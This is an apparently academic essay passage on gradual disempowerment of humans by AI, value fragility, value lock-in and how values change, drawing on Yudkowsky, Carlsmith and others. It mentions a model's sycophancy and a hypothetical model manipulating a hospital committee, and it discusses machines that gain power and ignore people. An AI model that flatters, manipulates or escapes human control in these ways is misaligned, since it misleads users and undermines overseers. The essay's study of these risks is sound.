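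Later work has developed the scenario more than it has tested it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart that leads from widespread AI use, through job losses, to people who can't afford to survive. The paper classes the process as unintentional and involving many agents, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come afterwards, for instance by meeting people's basic needs. The flowchart makes the steps easier to examine, but it isn't evidence that they will happen.

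### Whether a posthumanist can object

Posthumanists seem to have weak grounds for objecting to gradual disempowerment. Some of them hold that human control was never the right ideal, and if humans never governed themselves as humanists supposed, it is unclear what people would lose.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence because of their place in networks of work, taxation and obedience, and that they lose it as machines take that place. They don't claim that people were ever sovereign individuals, and Latour could describe the same loss in his own terms. It can also happen without anyone intending it, unlike the deliberate replacement of humans that some successionists favour. But describing how a network changes doesn't give anyone a reason to prevent the change, so a posthumanist who objects must also appeal to a value.

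The simplest objection to absolute disempowerment, in which people go hungry, is that it causes suffering. Anyone who cares about vulnerable creatures can make this objection without ranking humans above other animals. It doesn't apply to relative disempowerment, in which people may be very comfortable.

Hayles has an ecological reason to object. In *Bacteria to AI* she holds that humans are driving the planet towards catastrophe but are the only species that can act on a global scale to prevent it. Other species might therefore suffer if humans lost their influence. But this reason would disappear if machines protected the planet better than humans could. In *N. Katherine Hayles's Bacteria to AI* (2025), a short piece about the book, she describes the environmentalist James Lovelock's hope that machines free of all human commands would still want human help in keeping the earth cool. It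 would be reckless to count on that, but if Lovelock were right, Hayles's ecological argument would no longer justify giving people a say.

A posthumanist can make a stronger objection by appealing to answerability. A council tenant doesn't control the housing office, and few people think she should, but she can ask why it refused to mend her roof, appeal against the decision and vote against the councillors. She could accept Braidotti's view that people become who they are through their relations with others, and still want relations in which the weaker side can object. Gradual disempowerment would take away her ability to object, even if an automated housing office kept her roof in perfect repair.

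Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such a future to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Someone who gives priority to humans may object only because people would be in the cattle's position, while a posthumanist can also object to how cattle live now. But cattle can't demand an explanation from anyone, and at present only humans can demand one for them. So a posthumanist has a reason to protect human influence even if she never thought humans should be in control.

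## Preserving human values while allowing them to change

People could keep every vote and every right of appeal and still lose what they now care about, because their values might change. Few people would want all of today's values to last forever, since some are probably mistakes. But a society can also learn to enjoy cruelty, so it would be foolish to welcome every change. Defenders of human-centred values and their posthumanist critics therefore both need a way to tell an improvement from a loss.

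### What a single omission could cost

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the fear that AI will destroy humanity, gave the best-known argument for preserving human values in a 2009 blog post, *Value is Fragile*. It goes roughly like this:

1. What people value has many parts, and a future that lacked even one of the most important parts would be almost worthless by our lights.
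2. These parts don't appear in every possible mind, and greater intelligence doesn't supply the missing ones.
3. Powerful agents will arrange the future to suit whatever goals they have.

Conclusion: a future that isn't shaped by values reliably inherited from humans "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but doesn't get bored. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. A second wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

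Yudkowsky thinks most possible minds, even clever ones, would not get bored. In his view, they would behave like a man who moves to a new town, tries six cafés and then goes to the best one every day because looking further isn't worth the trouble. People who try a seventh café just for a change do so because evolution happened to give them a taste for novelty.

The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) examines this argument at length in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of ten essays on how agents with different values should treat one another. The best general reason he finds for thinking that small errors could be disastrous is that two standards that agree in ordinary cases can conflict in extreme ones. For example, when a town ranks its schools by exam results, the schools near the top probably teach better. But a head teacher who cared only about the ranking would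 expel the weakest pupils and drill the rest on past papers.

Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive. He also mentions the researcher Katja Grace's reply that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of difference. A future whose inhabitants enjoyed music slightly less than we do would still have value.

The third premise is also open to doubt. In a discussion of the post, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one commenter agrees that an agent relentlessly pursuing a badly chosen goal would produce a dull universe, but thinks this could happen only if one agent gained an overwhelming advantage over all the others. The economist Robin Hanson, who also rejects Yudkowsky's conclusion, asks whether the universe was terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answers that we call the result lucky because we judge it by the values it gave us. This answers Hanson's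 question but doesn't show that one agent will end up in charge.

Yudkowsky's argument does not require anyone to favour humans. He says he would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. In *In Praise of Boredom* he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and says that if aliens had evolved them too, "we might even want to be friends". On the companion website to their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares answer the question *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* by saying that they do care, because they have "broad cosmopolitan values".

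A posthumanist who would be sorry to see a machine turn every octopus into paperclips holds values that come from humans. Yudkowsky argues that the machine need not share her regret.

But the friendly aliens also show that he overstates his conclusion. They would not have inherited their sympathy from us, so a future can be good without values inherited from humans. He can still say that a mind is unlikely to have our values by chance if it neither inherited them nor evolved as we did.

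### Past mistakes and permanent ones

Posthumanists can answer that human values have always changed, and that making them permanent in the past would have preserved past cruelties too. If the citizens of ancient Athens had made their values permanent, slavery would still exist. People today probably have blind spots too, perhaps about keeping pigs in crates, and their descendants might be grateful for the chance to correct them.

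This is a strong objection to preserving a list of present opinions, but Yudkowsky's proposal is more flexible. He wants to preserve "morals and metamorals", where metamorals include the standards people use to revise their morals. He says people give up an old rule because of some higher rule. Critical posthumanists similarly use equality to criticise humanists who ranked people.

But metamorals, the standards people use to revise their morals, can also change. A European judge in 1600 might have settled a moral question by consulting the Bible, and many of his successors would not. If he had preserved both his morals and his metamorals, later generations could have corrected his reading of the Bible but not his way of settling questions. So a defender of preservation has to leave even the metamorals open to challenge. Negarestani, who thinks reason may revise every human trait, would insist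 on this.

*Value lock-in* occurs when one group or generation fixes the values that guide the future so firmly that nobody can later change them. This was hard in the past because tyrants died and children disagreed with their parents. A machine could keep the same goals indefinitely and pass them on to exact copies of itself, so any moral mistake its makers built into those goals could last as long as the machines did.

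In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis expected science eventually to let one generation choose the values of all later ones. Within that generation, a few hundred "conditioners" would make the choice for billions of people. Carlsmith, who discusses the book in one of his essays, points out that even if everyone alive took part in a fair and democratic decision, they would be very few compared with the people it affected.

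Lewis thought that only a belief in objective morality could stop the conditioners from being tyrants. Carlsmith mostly disagrees, though he accepts that it is hard to say how far people may shape others' values. Belief in objective morality would be no protection if the conditioners were sincerely wrong about what morality required, and later generations would need some way to tell them so.

The present generation can't avoid the problem by refusing to influence the future, because its choices will do so anyway. Forethought's *better futures*, an essay collection from a research organisation, considers lock-in alongside persistent path-dependence, in which an early choice keeps affecting later ones without completely settling them. For example, a country may be able to amend a hastily written constitution, but its politicians may still be arguing in the document's original terms two centuries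 later.

### Reasons, selection and replacement

Whether a change in values is a loss depends partly on how it comes about. People may change their values for *reasons* they can accept. Values can also spread or die out through *selection*, because some ways of life attract more followers, lead to more children or bring in more money than others. Or the people who hold the values may be *replaced* by others who don't.

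In 1785 Cambridge University held a Latin essay competition on whether it was right to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson, a student, entered mainly to win, and he did. But what he had read about the slave trade horrified him, and on the ride to London he concluded that somebody ought to end it. He spent much of his life trying. Clarkson already thought cruelty was wrong, and the evidence changed what he was prepared to tolerate by that standard. Abolition did not come only from such changes of mind. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by revolt, and the British Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation when it abolished slavery in most of the empire.

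Machines could take part in this sort of change. Suppose a hospital committee uses a language model to check its rules for allocating kidneys. The model identifies a disadvantage for patients who live far away, although the committee says distance shouldn't matter. The members check the figures and change the rules. But if the model had got the same result by giving each member whatever argument was most likely to sway her, it would have been manipulating them instead of giving them reasons. One test for manipulation is whether the members would still accept the change once they knew how the model had persuaded them.

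The Shakers, an American religious community, are an example of selection. In the mid-nineteenth century, several thousand Shakers lived in celibacy, owned property in common, and had both women and men as leaders. When they stopped attracting enough converts, their villages closed one by one, and only a handful of Shakers remain today. Their beliefs about property and equality lost ground along with celibacy, without anyone having to refute them.

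In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company had trained the model partly on users' ratings, and people tend to give good ratings to answers that agree with them. So the training favoured flattery, though no engineer had decided it was good. If millions of people took advice from models trained this way, they might come to value being agreed with over being right, without anyone arguing for that change. People noticed the flattery and OpenAI could reverse the update, which the Shakers could not do with their change.

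Selection isn't always harmful. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* argues that real-world results settle some questions, since people who pay attention will drop policies that fail. Its example is the Chinese government advising the Cuban government to introduce market reforms. But a policy can succeed for the people who run it and be terrible for everyone else, as with slave plantations, which made money for centuries.

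Replacement is usually the worst of the three. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had an old law against killing. When two Māori tribes invaded in 1835, the Moriori met and decided to keep the law rather than fight. The invaders killed about three hundred of them and enslaved the rest. Moriori descendants still honour the law, but for decades after the invasion hardly anyone on the islands was free to live by it, so its disappearance from public life is not evidence of whether it was a good law.

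A machine could replace the people who hold a court's values without hurting them, and lock in some of those values at the same time. Suppose a town retires its magistrates and buys software trained on the sentences they passed in 2026. One magistrate used to let young people off with a warning if they seemed sorry, and she had been growing more lenient each year. She is unharmed, but nobody with her outlook now decides cases, and the software will keep sentencing as the magistrates did in 2026.

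### Approving every step

If only change through reasons is trustworthy, it may not be enough for each generation to approve of the next. Suppose each generation keeps 95 per cent of the values of the one before and considers the rest an acceptable change. After twenty generations, or about five hundred years, only about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰) of the original values remain. The first generation might be appalled by the last, even though each generation approved of the next.

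The result is worse if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks. If sympathy, the dislike of endless repetition and concern for conscious experience each have an independent 36 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that all three survive is only about 5 per cent.

But the calculation treats every value as equally likely to be replaced. People might instead hold a hundred values, eighty of which never change, with each generation replacing five of the other twenty. Each generation would still keep 95 per cent of its predecessor's values, but about eighty of the original hundred would remain after twenty generations. So it matters a great deal whether changes affect people's deepest commitments or only their taste in hobbies and manners.

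A 64 per cent loss isn't necessarily bad either, because some of the lost values may not have been worth keeping. We need a way to judge the end result as well as the steps. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith notes that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more Greek. He says this proves little, since beings of almost any kind, even creatures that wanted as much suffering as possible, would be glad that nobody had created different beings instead. He suggests asking whether the Greeks would have been glad. If someone could have explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, and he had come to agree, he would have been wrong by his own standards to prevent its abolition.

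Hanson's view makes this test hard to pass. He thinks values have changed mainly through competition, chance and economic growth, and that even without AI our descendants' values would eventually differ greatly from ours. If he is right, the Greeks might have remained horrified by us however carefully we explained ourselves. He concludes that people who fear machines with strange values should fear future humans just as much, and accuses them of prejudice against the machines. But as Carlsmith says, if our descendants' values would horrify us even after we fully understood them, that seems to be a reason to influence the future rather than stop caring about it.

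### How distrust becomes a wish for control

Carlsmith is uneasy about where this could lead. He uses the term *deep atheism* for a distrust of both nature and intelligence. A deep atheist thinks nature is indifferent to us and a mind can become cleverer without becoming kinder. In a 2024 lecture on the series, he adds a distrust of competition, because an agent that will give up something good for more power has an advantage over one that won't.

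Someone who believes all this, and also that value is fragile, will think the future can go well only if somebody with the right values controls it. Carlsmith asks who that could be. Some of his friends would be content to repeat a single blissful experience for ever, or to live inside a machine that only simulated friendship. By Yudkowsky's standards, they would ruin the universe. Even your own later self may be a threat, since reading a book or falling in love could alter your values slightly. A person who followed this reasoning to the end would trust only her present self to rule everything.

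Carlsmith says clearly that Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view, but argues that nothing in the abstract argument rules it out. One way to avoid it is to notice that the argument depends on whether we would like the universe each person would make as an all-powerful dictator. Most of us have neighbours whose universe we would dislike, and we live beside them safely because they will never have such power. Carlsmith therefore thinks the danger from AI depends on the balance of power as well as on values.

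A commenter on the essay argues that if every new agent with different values made the world worse for us, population growth would too, and we should wish there were 800 million people instead of 8 billion. That seems wrong, since other people also grow our food and invent medicines.

In the lecture, Carlsmith describes a neighbour who spends his time in his garden on a hobby that seems pointless. Even if you are sure he would enjoy something else more, you may not climb over the fence and rearrange his things. If he is torturing someone there, though, the fence doesn't protect him from interference. Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, named after the imaginary machine that wants only paperclips, appeals to this sort of tolerance. He thinks that people who compare humans with such a machine, as if the two differed only in what they wanted more of, forget how much of human ethics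 concerns living with those who want other things.

Respect for difference can justify leaving others alone, keeping agreements with them and caring about what happens to them, whether they are humans or machines. But it can't justify trusting them with unlimited power, because those who deserve respect can still be dangerous. Carlsmith's cautionary example is Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska and loved them, until one killed and ate him.

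Respect also allows some influence over which minds will exist. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you push it towards another button, which creates Bill, who cares about moral rules, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. But Carlsmith admits that training an AI today is less like choosing between buttons, because developers repeatedly alter a system that already exists. If such systems have interests, some of what developers do to them might be seriously wrong.

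These ideas offer more guidance on how to behave than on how to stay safe. *the technology of liberalism*, a later essay that builds on Carlsmith's, quotes him asking "what makes a boundary bind?" A fence keeps your neighbour out partly because the police would come if he broke it down. If machines became far stronger than people and didn't care about them, people might be unable to enforce a boundary. A commenter on Carlsmith's series agrees with most of it but says nobody has a workable plan for dealing with superintelligent AI through niceness and boundaries, and Carlsmith himself says they would not be enough.

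Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, is more hopeful about the universe. He accepts that it doesn't care about us, but finds it remarkable that such small creatures can understand their surroundings and build safe places within them, such as immune systems and courts. This is a good reason not to assume that whatever people don't control will go badly. But, as he recognises, it doesn't show that the safe places will last. He says superintelligent AI is testing his optimism, because a civilisation clever enough to build courts could also build something that destroys them.

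### Whose values

This still leaves open whose values people should preserve. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV says that making AI more moral is not enough if a few people decide what that morality is. People can agree with this without sharing his theology. Suppose a company trains a model that advises families and doctors in forty countries. The company's staff believe that adults should put their own careers first, and the model reflects this. When a woman in a village where daughters look after their parents asks what to do about her father, the model gently encourages her to find him a care home. Even if the advice is good and the staff mean well, the company is close to doing what Lewis's conditioners did if millions of people receive the same advice and no one in the village can question the staff or change the model.

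Asking the company to use "human values" wouldn't help much, because humans disagree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people might come to agree after reflection, or might trade if they didn't. It accepts that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible, but argues that this doesn't necessarily make them very unlikely. Few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but many aeroplanes exist because engineers set out to build them. People could likewise aim at a good future. Those who wanted wilderness and those who wanted cities full of new minds could each have part of a very large universe.

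But trade works best for those who have something to offer. The woman's village might have little that the company wants, so it would need a right to object that didn't depend on its bargaining power.
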